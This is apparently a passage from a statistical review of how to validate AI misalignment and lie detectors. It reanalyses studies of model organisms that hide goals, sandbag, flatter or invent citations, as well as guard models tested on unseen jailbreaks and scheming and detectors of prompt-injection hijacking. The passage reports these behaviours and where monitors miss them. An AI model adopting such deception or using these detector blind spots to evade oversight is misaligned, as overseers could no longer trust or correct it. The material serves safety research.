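A permutation test can't give a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of arrangements. If the detector fails on $f$ of $k$ organisms and the flag perfectly separates those failures from the other organisms, the one-sided p-value is $1/\binom{k}{f}$. With two failures among five organisms there are ten arrangements, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.1. The table shows this minimum p-value alongside the lower end of the exact 95% interval for sensitivity when the flag catches every failure.

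| Failing organisms | Sensitivity interval starts at | Smallest one-sided p, 5 organisms | Smallest one-sided p, 8 organisms | Smallest one-sided p, 15 organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |

Adding organisms on which the detector works lowers the p-value but doesn't change the sensitivity interval. With two failures among 15 organisms, perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.01, which is good evidence that the flag has some relation to failure. The flag could still miss most failures, because the interval for its sensitivity starts at 16%. A paper that reports only the p-value would leave out the sensitivity interval, which matters most to someone relying on the flag.

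If the detector never fails, the study cannot estimate the flag's sensitivity, though it can still measure false alarms. It also cannot show that the flag is unnecessary, because a detector that works on all eight organisms tested might still fail on up to 37% of new ones, by the exact interval.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) illustrates how having few positive cases can limit a study with plenty of data. The study divided smartphone data from 38 students into 1,938 overlapping or successive week-long records and used them to identify the seven students who scored above a cut-off on a depression questionnaire. The AUROC was 0.64, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.86. At the chosen threshold, the classifier identified one of the seven. Alve's bootstrap interval for that sensitivity runs from 0% to 43%, while an exact interval would run from 0.4% to 58%.

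### Choosing the flag afterwards

All the p-values so far assume that the researcher had one flag and fixed its rules in advance. Suppose instead that someone tries ten flags, all useless and independent of one another, and reports the best. Each has a 2/56 chance of reaching 14/15 or better, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-\left(\frac{54}{56}\right)^{10}\approx0.30$$

The chance that at least one separates the failures perfectly is about one in six.

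The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of flags tried. With three failures among eight organisms, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/56. Correcting for three flags raises it to 3/56, or 0.054, so even a perfect result would not be significant at the 0.05 level. With these eight organisms, a result can reach significance only if at most two flags are tried.

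Real flags are rarely independent. For example, Mahalanobis scores from neighbouring layers will often flag the same organisms, which makes the Bonferroni correction too strict. Alve's method accounts for this overlap by repeating the whole search on shuffled labels. In a detector study, the researcher would go through all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight organisms as failures, find the best flag for each, and count how often its AUROC is at least as high as the one reported.

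Alve tested what happens without the repeated search, using simulated data with no real effect and eight candidate models. Shuffling the labels only for the winning model gave false positives 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the search was repeated for every shuffle. These rates are rough because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, but the shortcut clearly set the significance threshold too low. Repeating the search raised the AUROC needed for significance at the 5% level from about 0.67 to 0.72. Alve adds that the method can't correct for choices a researcher had already made after looking at the same data. Those require either a plan registered in advance or new cases.

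Comparing flags is also unfair if they come with different detectors. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some methods for scoring confidence change the classifier, which changes the set of errors to catch. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, and so get a better score. A researcher comparing two novelty flags should therefore use the same detector for both, so that both are tested on the same failing organisms.

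### Moving the thresholds

Choosing the flag's cut-off can also inflate its sensitivity, as the earlier drop from 3 out of 3 to 2 out of 3 showed. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the same bias in depression screening by drawing simulated studies from a large database and choosing the best cut-off separately in each. The chosen cut-offs overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies with 100 participants and 1.8 points in studies with 1,000. Specificity, the share of healthy people correctly passed, stayed within about one point of the truth. It may have been less biased because most participants in such studies don't have depression, so specificity is computed from more people.

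Moving the threshold for detector failure changes the result too. Here are the invented results with five different thresholds and the flag unchanged:

| Detector fails below | Failing organisms | Failures the flag catches | Flag's AUROC | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | G | 1 of 1 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | G, H | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | E, G, H | 3 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| 0.90 | E, F, G, H | 3 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.057 |
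| 0.93 | C, E, F, G, H | 3 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.125 |

At a threshold of 0.90, F counts as a failure that the flag misses, so the sensitivity falls to 75% and the ranking is no longer significant at the 5% level. At 0.75, the ranking is perfect. A researcher could defend any of these thresholds, so they have to choose one before seeing the results.

*Dichotomization* describes the same freedom in research on body mass index. Researchers can split people at the mean, the median or another percentile, or at the point that puts equal numbers of cases in each group. They can also search the middle half of the distribution for the cut-off with the smallest standard error. A detector study should instead base its failure threshold on the developer's intended use, such as the lowest AUROC at which a low detector score would still count as evidence of safety. Results at other thresholds are still useful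 if readers know which threshold the researchers chose in advance.

### A non-significant result

Fisher's two-sided p-value of 0.14 does not show that the flag is useless. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the flag were unrelated to failure, and data can be unsurprising because there are few of them. Suppose a flag fires on 90% of the organisms that defeat the detector and 20% of the rest, which would make it very useful. With three failures and five working organisms, Fisher's one-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the flag catches all three failures and raises no false alarms. The probability of that is 0.9³ × 0.8⁵, or 0.24, so about three in four studies of this flag would not find a significant result.

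Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as evidence of no effect. To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher has to state the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. In Halsey's invented example, a difference of less than 10 beats per minute between the heart rates of walking and rutting deer is too small to matter. A p-value of 0.245 can go with an interval entirely within 10 beats of zero, which shows that any difference is negligible, or with one that extends beyond 10 beats, which leaves the question open.

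The smallest useful sensitivity for a flag might be 50%, and no result from three failing organisms could show that the flag's sensitivity is below that. Suppose the flag had caught one of the three failures and raised two false alarms among the five working organisms. It would look worthless, with a two-sided Fisher p-value of 1, but the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.8% to 91%. Even if the flag had missed all three failures, the interval would extend to 71%. Halsey uses a 90% interval for this purpose, which corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level, but that would still extend to 63%.

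Repeating a small study does not solve this if people only compare whether the results were significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise replication projects that counted a second non-significant result as a successful replication of the first. Small enough samples almost guarantee such a success. If two teams each tested a flag on five organisms, two of them failures, both would get one-sided p-values of at least 0.1 even if the flag separated the failures perfectly each time, so they would agree that it had no significant effect.

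## What do published detector tests show when each organism or failure type counts once?

A limited search found no published study that tests a detector with a novelty flag on model organisms, leaving out one organism at a time. Of the closest studies, some hold out whole types of failure but don't use model organisms, and others use model organisms but train a separate detector for each one. Several give enough detail to redo the statistics with each organism or failure type counted once. We calculated the gains, means and intervals over organisms or failure types in this section from the published figures.

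### Seven failure types that a guard model never saw

The closest published test is MOOD, in which Feng and colleagues tested a detector and novelty scores together on failures missing from the training data. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that little is new to them, so the researchers trained their own on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested on seven failure types excluded from that set. To check that these types were absent, they had a judge model look for each one in a sample of the training data. It flagged 0.3% to 7.8% of conversations, depending on the type, and the researchers attributed most of these matches to the judge's mistakes.

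They combined the guard model's score with a novelty score by adding the two:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest that doesn't reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. For every method, the alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed. The table gives recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. "Both scores" means perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together.

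| Failure type | Guard alone | Guard + both scores | Gain (points) | Guard + Mahalanobis | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% | 23.7 | 64.7% | 18.4 |
| False reports about tools that failed or don't exist | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.1 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 | 8.5% | 5.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
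| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% | 14.3 | 47.7% | 10.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 10.0 | 53.8% | 3.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 7.0 | 87.8% | 5.1 |
| **Mean of the seven** | 31.3% | 39.2% | 7.9 | 38.1% | 6.8 |

Adding both scores gains 7.9 points on average, with a 95% t interval from −0.4 to 16.2. Adding only the Mahalanobis score gains less, 6.8 points, but its interval of 1.3 to 12.3 excludes zero because the gains vary less between types. In the sign-flip test, the p-value for the Mahalanobis score alone is 2/128, or 0.016, because all seven gains are positive. For both scores together it is 8/128, or 0.06. The results for all seven types come from one guard model, so there are no overlapping folds to correct for, but the intervals apply only to that model.

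The seven test sets contain 10,235 conversations. If the failure types were fixed and only the conversations could vary, the interval around 7.9 would run from about 6.7 to 9.0. That is probably too wide, because it treats the two methods' results as independent when both scored the same conversations. Counting failure types instead of conversations makes the interval about seven times as wide. Feng and colleagues put 90% bootstrap intervals on some of their averages but don't state whether they resampled conversations or failure types.

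The headline averages, 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both scores, also include an eighth test set of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The guard model alone catches 90.8% of these conversations, and using both scores catches 91.1%. Including this set makes performance on new failures look better than it is and the gain from using both scores look slightly smaller.

The alarm threshold adds uncertainty that the spread between failure types can't reveal. It depends on 2,160 familiar safe conversations, of which about 22 lie above it, and an error in the threshold would shift recall on all seven types together. An appendix gives average recall at other false-alarm rates. Adding the Mahalanobis score gains 1.2 points when 0.5% of safe conversations may trigger an alarm, 4.3 points at 1% and 12.2 points at 2%. (The main results imply 6.0 points at 1%, and the paper doesn't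 explain the difference.)

One of the paper's main claims depends heavily on the choice of failure types. Feng and colleagues report that a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both novelty scores matches or beats a guard model about 20 times larger without them. Across the seven failure types, the smaller model with the scores leads by 1.4 points on average, with an interval from −7.0 to 9.7. It is 18.5 points better on scheming but 12.1 points worse on attempts to control the user. The average could favour either system if the benchmark included a few more failure types like one of these two.

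Testing more base models doesn't solve this. The researchers repeated the experiment on six, and the average gain from both scores ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 points. On insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools, recall never changed by more than 0.6 points. The repetitions are good evidence that these three types are hard for this method, but the experiment still covers only seven types.

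### Unusual conversations and missed failures

A novelty score is most useful if it adds alarms where the guard model fails, but in MOOD it mostly didn't. The combination with both scores reduced the guard model's misses by 44% on jailbreaks, 40% on attempts to control the user, 23% on scheming and 20% on flattery. On the three types where the guard model caught less than 3%, the combination reduced misses by less than 1%.

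Feng and colleagues instead report that adding the Mahalanobis score helped most on the failure types whose activations lay furthest from those of familiar conversations, including insecure code. But they measured the relative change in recall, which is infinite for any rise from zero. For their largest Qwen model, recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, while recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, so a developer would still miss about 97% of the insecure code.

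Adding the Mahalanobis score to the guard model led to alarms on 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. The Swahili set therefore counts as a false alarm and the insecure code as an unflagged failure. The other failure types are harder to place in the four-cell table because the paper reports results for these novelty scores only in combination with the guard model.

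Swahili is also the only harmless type in the benchmark. The 500 conversations measure the false-alarm rate on Swahili well, but they count as only one example of unfamiliar harmless conversations in general. If we count a type as flagged when most of its conversations are flagged, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of harmless types flagged is 2.5% to 100%.

### Training on all failure types but one

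Feng and colleagues also ran a leave-one-type-out test of the guard model, without a novelty score. For each failure type, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six test sets, then measured recall on the type left out. For Gemma 2 9B, recall improved on all seven types, by an average of 20.5 points. The gains ranged from 1.9 points on insecure code to 44.5 on scheming. Because they vary so much, the interval around the average is wide, from 4.9 to 36.1 points, even without allowing for the training data that the seven guard models share.

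Much of the improvement may come from training on similar failure types rather than from variety itself. Recall on false reports about tools rose from 0.6% to 30.7% with all six extra sets, but adding only the set on hidden tool use raised it to 28.4%. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained guard models with one extra set each. For each failure type, they counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models not trained on that type flagged it. If variety itself helps, a single model trained on all six sets should do better than those six models combined.

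It did so by 23.2 points on scheming and 17.2 on hidden tool use, but was 7.4 points behind on jailbreaks. The two were within 2.3 points of each other on the other four types. The average advantage is 4.9 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 15.1. The comparison slightly favours the union, because six models that each raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations could together raise them on up to 6%.

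On all six base models, the single model beat the union on scheming and lost to it on attempts to control the user. The effect of variety differs between failure types, and chance can't easily explain the difference. With only seven types, a developer can't tell which of these results the next type of failure would resemble.

### Eight planted models

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a separate result for each of eight model organisms. Each organism has a hidden goal or habit and denies it when asked. The researchers compared these lies with honest denials, in which an organism denies having another organism's goal. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the activations with a probe.

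The table shows the results for the axial probe, a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. The intervals come from resampling the questions. The last column gives the AUROC when the conversation already contained an example of the organism's hidden behaviour.

| Organism | AUROC (95% interval over questions) | Lies caught at a 2% false-alarm rate | AUROC with an example |
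|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 94% | 1.00 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 (0.90–0.96) | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers' ideas | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 42% | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | 17% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 25% | 0.88 |
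| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 (0.73–0.87) | 48% | 0.93 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 (0.54–0.71) | 5% | 0.93 |

The eight organisms have a mean AUROC of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.11, close to the 0.85 and 0.118 in the invented example. With organisms as the sample, the 95% t interval for the mean runs from 0.77 to 0.96. If the organisms were fixed and only the questions varied, it would run from about 0.85 to 0.88. Noise from the choice of questions accounts for about 5% of the variance between the eight AUROCs, so adding questions would barely narrow the interval for the mean. The prediction interval for a ninth organism runs from 0.58 to the maximum of 1.

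These figures, like the medians given earlier, do not measure transfer to a new organism, because the researchers trained a separate probe on each organism's own activations.

The study doesn't include a novelty flag, and adding one would test very little. With the failure threshold of 0.80 from the invented example, the axial probe fails only on the organism that underperforms at maths. Even a flag that perfectly singled out that organism would give a one-sided p-value of 0.125. A simpler linear probe also fails on the organism that assumes the user is male, where it scores 0.76.

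Which organisms count as failures also depends on the measure. The probe has a higher AUROC on the self-promoting organism (0.90) than on the organism that assumes the user is female (0.81), but at a 2% false-alarm rate it catches only 17% of the self-promoting organism's lies, compared with 48% of the other's. A developer who needs few false alarms would therefore define failure by recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

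The one failure may be due to the organism rather than the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths organism doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it with no prior context. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it too did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the organism underperforming.

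If they are right, the denial without an example wasn't a lie, and the organism shouldn't count as a detector failure. But without it, a study of a novelty flag would have no failures. A researcher should set the criteria for a valid organism, like the failure threshold, before running the detector. Otherwise, researchers are most likely to question an organism's validity when the detector does badly on it.

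### From instructed lies to trained ones

The drop from instructed to trained lies that Cooney and colleagues found differed between detectors. They too trained each detector separately for every organism, so they tested transfer from one kind of lying to another, not from one organism to the next. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
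|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the model's answer scores a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75). It looks useless by balanced accuracy largely because its threshold was badly placed for the organisms' scores. The researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions would trigger an alarm. A judge model that reads the organisms' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

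The three detectors in the table didn't all fail for the same reason. The researchers imitated the two organisms that assume the user's gender by prompting the untrained base model with a description of the behaviour. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these imitations, so it seems to have failed on the organisms because the behaviour was trained into them. The other two detectors stayed close to 0.50 even on the imitations, so the behaviour itself was enough to make them fail.

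A novelty flag would have to respond both to unfamiliar behaviour in the text and to fine-tuning that alters the activations but leaves the text much the same. A perplexity score might detect the first but is unlikely to detect the second, for which a score based on activations seems more promising. Nobody has tested either score on these organisms.

The published results are medians and averages for three families of organisms, which isn't enough to calculate an interval over organisms. The error bars are standard errors across the models in each family. One family contains only the maths organism, built on two base models, so its error bar reflects the difference between base models but not between hidden behaviours.

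Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight organisms from this study and compared their axial probe with that study's probe on the reply to "did you lie?". The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the older one. The axial probe scored about 0.17 higher on the family of four organisms and 0.12 higher on the two that assume a gender, but about 0.04 lower on the maths organism. The two tests also differed in training data, questions and honest examples, so the probe's design explains only part of the gap. Because the organisms are largely the same, the two studies together cover hardly more hidden behaviours than one alone.

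### Unseen types of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors transfer between types of lie. They used open models with no planted behaviour. They asked questions neutrally to record what the models believed, then applied pressure and looked for answers that contradicted those beliefs. The 12 settings include a chess program threatened with shutdown if it plays too well, a company spokesperson hiding the reason for a recall, and a model that copies a marked answer and then invents a justification. Together, the settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

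They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the lie types and holding out the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the unseen types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Validating the detector only on familiar lie types would therefore have overstated its performance on new ones.

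Adding more examples didn't close the gap. Each detector trained on about 5,000 examples, but most of the improvement came within the first 400. Combining several datasets for more variety didn't help on new types either.

Hopkins and colleagues don't give an interval over lie types for the AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75. Halving the 12 settings leaves six to test on. If the AUROC varied as much between those six as it does between the eight organisms above, the 95% interval for the mean would extend about 0.12 to either side. The result may also depend on which of the 924 possible splits is used. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance, but a detector trained on models' false claims that they can't handle pictures made of text characters did well on the chess lies. A split that separates those last two settings would therefore make transfer look easier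 than one that keeps them together.

A judge model with access to all the background information changed about 25% of the original labels. In the setting where models go easier on messages presented as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Some apparent failures on unseen types may therefore be labeling errors.

This study still offers some of the best support for the idea behind novelty flags, because surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie. If a novelty score could measure that similarity, it might predict where a detector will fail. But Hopkins and colleagues judged similarity by inspecting the settings after seeing which detectors transferred, rather than by computing a distance.

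### A novelty measure that depends on the detector

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has hijacked it with instructions hidden in the web pages, emails or files it reads. Their explicit measure of novelty is tool coverage, the share of test calls that use a tool also found in the training data. To vary coverage without changing anything else, they hid a random selection of the tool names at test time.

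When most tools were familiar, some detectors that read tool names ranked above ones that looked only at general behaviour, such as the number of calls. The ranking reversed once tool coverage fell below about 50%, because of how the name-reading detectors handle unfamiliar tools. One, for instance, represents them all with the same "unknown" entry, which still held arbitrary numbers because no tool had been unknown during training.

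The researchers then retrained this detector with 20% of the tool names replaced by the unknown entry, so that it could learn to handle them. The reversal disappeared. The test data were as unfamiliar as before, but low coverage no longer meant that this detector would fall behind. A novelty flag validated with one detector may therefore give needless warnings with a better one, so a developer who retrains the detector has to validate the flag again.

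Tool coverage also captures only one kind of novelty. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of agent records and tested them on another, where about 70% of the records contained no familiar tool. The detectors did no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52, although one had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. But the benchmarks also differed in how the attacks worked, which models produced the records and what counted as a successful attack. Because all 2,686 test records come from a single new benchmark, this test can't show which of these differences caused the failure.

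## When do two organisms count as separate evidence?

Two model organisms are separate evidence only to the extent that the detector's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. The 2,686 test records of Abbasi and colleagues all came from one new benchmark, so they amounted to a single new case. A collection of model organisms can likewise contain fewer separate cases than models, because researchers often build many models from a few behaviours, training methods and base models (the models they start from).

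### Many models from few ingredients

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of 56 organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, each built in four ways. To plant a behaviour, the team trained the model on either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that gave nothing away or by using a method that also penalised confessions. All 56 organisms started from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, though the team also released a copy of the set on a smaller Qwen model.

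Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms combine seven behaviours with two closely related base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 combinations is missing because that model did not lie consistently enough. The behaviours form three families: four adapted from AuditBench, two that assume the user's gender, and one that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the seven organisms on Qwen 3.6 and added one of their own. The three papers' organisms add up to 77, but only 70 are different models, and these have at most 18 different behaviours.

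Both the behaviour and the training recipe affect how hard an organism is to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question each model 16 times and guess its hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs on the four models that had it, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the best added tool, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its success rate across all models was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models.

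A team that had built only the document-trained models would have reported a success rate of about 85%, and an interval over its 14 behaviours would not have revealed the 31%. These are success rates for audits, not AUROCs, but a detector's performance could depend on the training recipe in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite work by Szablewski and others in which interpretability results from organisms depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the organisms.

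### The effective number of organisms

Suppose $k$ organisms come in groups of $c$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the detector's true AUROCs on two organisms from the same group. The design effect for transcripts from one organism then applies one level up, to organisms from one group, so the $k$ organisms are worth this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

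For AuditBench the answer depends on what makes organisms alike:

| Shared feature that matters | Groups | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 14 groups of 4 | 35 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Recipe | 4 groups of 14 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Base model | 1 group of 56 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Each row assumes that only one shared feature matters, whereas the agent's results depended on at least two. If behaviour, recipe and base model independently account for shares $\rho_B$, $\rho_R$ and $\rho_M$ of the variance, the effective number for AuditBench is given by

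$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{\rho_B}{14}+\frac{\rho_R}{4}+\rho_M+\frac{1-\rho_B-\rho_R-\rho_M}{56}$$

Nobody has measured how much of the variance comes from behaviour, recipe and base model for a misalignment detector, so the shares used here are invented. If behaviour accounts for half of the variance, the recipe for a fifth and the base model for none, the 56 organisms provide as much evidence as 11 independent ones. If the base model accounts for a tenth, they provide only as much as 5.3, and adding more organisms built on Llama 3.3 could not raise that above 10.

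The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues give a rough estimate of $\rho$ for one small set of organisms. Their axial probe had similar AUROCs within the family of four organisms adapted from AuditBench and within the family of two that assume a gender. The other two organisms, each a family of its own, had the lowest and highest AUROCs. An analysis of variance by family gives a $\rho$ of about 0.99, so the eight organisms count as about three independent ones. Using the four family averages as the sample gives a mean AUROC of 0.84 with a 95% interval from 0.58 to the maximum of 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.96 over the eight organisms.

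That estimate of $\rho$ is poor, because only two of the families have more than one member. It also depends on the detector as much as on the organisms. For the activation oracle tested on the same eight organisms, $\rho$ is about 0.73.

### Leaving out a behaviour, a recipe or a base model

If a researcher leaves out a single AuditBench model, three others with the same behaviour stay in the training data. The test then simulates encountering a known organism that has been retrained in a different way. To simulate encountering a behaviour that is missing from the training data, the researcher has to leave out all four models.

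| Left out together | Folds in AuditBench | New case it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| All models with one behaviour | 14 folds of 4 | An unfamiliar behaviour that arises through familiar training |
| All models with one recipe | 4 folds of 14 | A familiar behaviour that arises in a new way |
| All models on one base model | 2 folds of 56, with the Qwen copies | Familiar behaviours and training in a new base model |

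Anthropic's study of fine-tuned lie detectors trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest, which is the first kind of split. The second kind has four folds but fewer distinct cases, because the recipes combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of preventing confession. Simulating a new way of planting means leaving out all 28 document-trained models or all 28 transcript-trained ones, which gives only two folds. A t interval from two results has a multiplier of 12.7, so it is too wide to be useful in practice. An interval from two base models has the same problem.

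A developer's next model may be new in several respects at once. Researchers can imitate a model with both a new behaviour and a new recipe by testing each AuditBench organism with a detector trained only on organisms that differ from it in both, which leaves 39 of the other 55. The novelty flag's reference data must also be limited to those 39, because including organisms with the same behaviour or recipe makes the held-out organism look familiar and the flag less likely to fire.

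A method can also be designed using relatives of the models it is later tested on. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on 12 models covering six behaviours. Their main results include all 14 behaviours, so 24 of the 56 test models share a behaviour with the development models. Results on the other eight behaviours alone would give a cleaner test.

### Does the organism hold the belief it denies?

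An organism tests a lie detector only if it believes what it denies. If it doesn't, its denial is honest, and the detector is right to give it a low score.

Cooney and colleagues kept only denials in which the model's chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. But the training examples contained such reasoning, so the organism could have learned to write it without using the belief anywhere else. The researchers therefore also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks that required the belief without asking about it. A maths organism might get a problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

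The gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. Even a perfect organism would score below 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. Another team's earlier organism, trained to believe that the user is female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions.

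Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of checking beliefs this way. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so an organism passes only if some method can already detect its lies. The organisms that pass may be easier to catch than a model that hides its beliefs well.

The two teams read the evidence on AuditBench differently. Cooney and colleagues list it among the collections whose makers did not check the models' beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues take confessions as a sign that the models know about their behaviour. Before being trained not to confess, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the document-trained models had learned from descriptions of their own behaviour and may have been repeating them.

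The evidence on the maths organism is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has a hidden goal, at least in a conversation without maths, partly because the axial probe's AUROC rose when they added an example of it underperforming. The activation oracle also did poorly on this organism, catching only 6% of its denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, compared with 13% to 99% for the other seven.

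However, the researchers had kept only denials whose chain of thought mentioned the goal, so the organism did write that it underperforms. They note that it tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms write that they do or know something. The added example also raised the AUROC on the other seven organisms, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to belief. The 94% from Cooney and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it comes from conversations that do contain maths.

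A model can hold a belief in one context and not in another. One organism promotes a fictional cloud company only when its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, so its denial of promoting the company is honest when the user is on the free tier. The axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and only 2% of the free-tier ones. A researcher who labelled every denial from this organism a lie would have wrongly counted the unflagged free-tier denials as misses.

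### One doubtful label among eight

Suppose a share $q$ of an organism's supposed lies are in fact honest, and that the detector scores them like its other honest answers. Each of these outranks a correctly labelled honest answer only half of the time, so if the detector's AUROC on the real lies is $A$, the measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-q)A+\frac{q}{2}$$

If about 70% of the maths organism's denials without the added example were honest, wrong labels alone would explain why adding the example raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93.

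In the invented example, the detector has an AUROC of 0.78 on organism E, just below the failure threshold of 0.80. If a fifth of the responses labeled as E's lies are actually honest, the AUROC on the real lies is 0.85, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. E then no longer counts as a failure, and the flag's warning about it becomes a false alarm. If G turns out to have no hidden belief, it has no lies to detect and must be removed from the set.

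| Labels | Failures the flag catches (95% interval) | False alarms | Fisher's test, one-sided p | Ranking, one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 3 of 3 (29% to 100%) | 1 of 5 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| A fifth of E's lies are honest | 2 of 2 (16% to 100%) | 2 of 6 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| G has no hidden belief | 2 of 2 (16% to 100%) | 1 of 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The doubt about E does not change the ranking, because G and H have the highest flag rates, but it weakens every other result. More transcripts would not help, since a wrong belief label affects all of an organism's transcripts in the same direction. If each of the eight organisms independently had even a 10% chance of a wrong label, there would be a 57% chance that at least one label was wrong. A researcher can still repeat the analysis leaving out each doubtful organism, as long as the doubt comes from a belief check and not from the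 detector's score.

### Detectors that recognise the model

Mislabelled lies usually make a detector look worse than it is, but a detector that can tell which model wrote a text will look better than it is if the honest and dishonest texts come from different models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that read embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging (interval 82% to 94%) in tests that mixed models, but only 2% (interval 0% to 8%) when the texts compared came from the same model. They could also distinguish honest texts by two different models with high accuracy, which shows that they had learned to recognise models.

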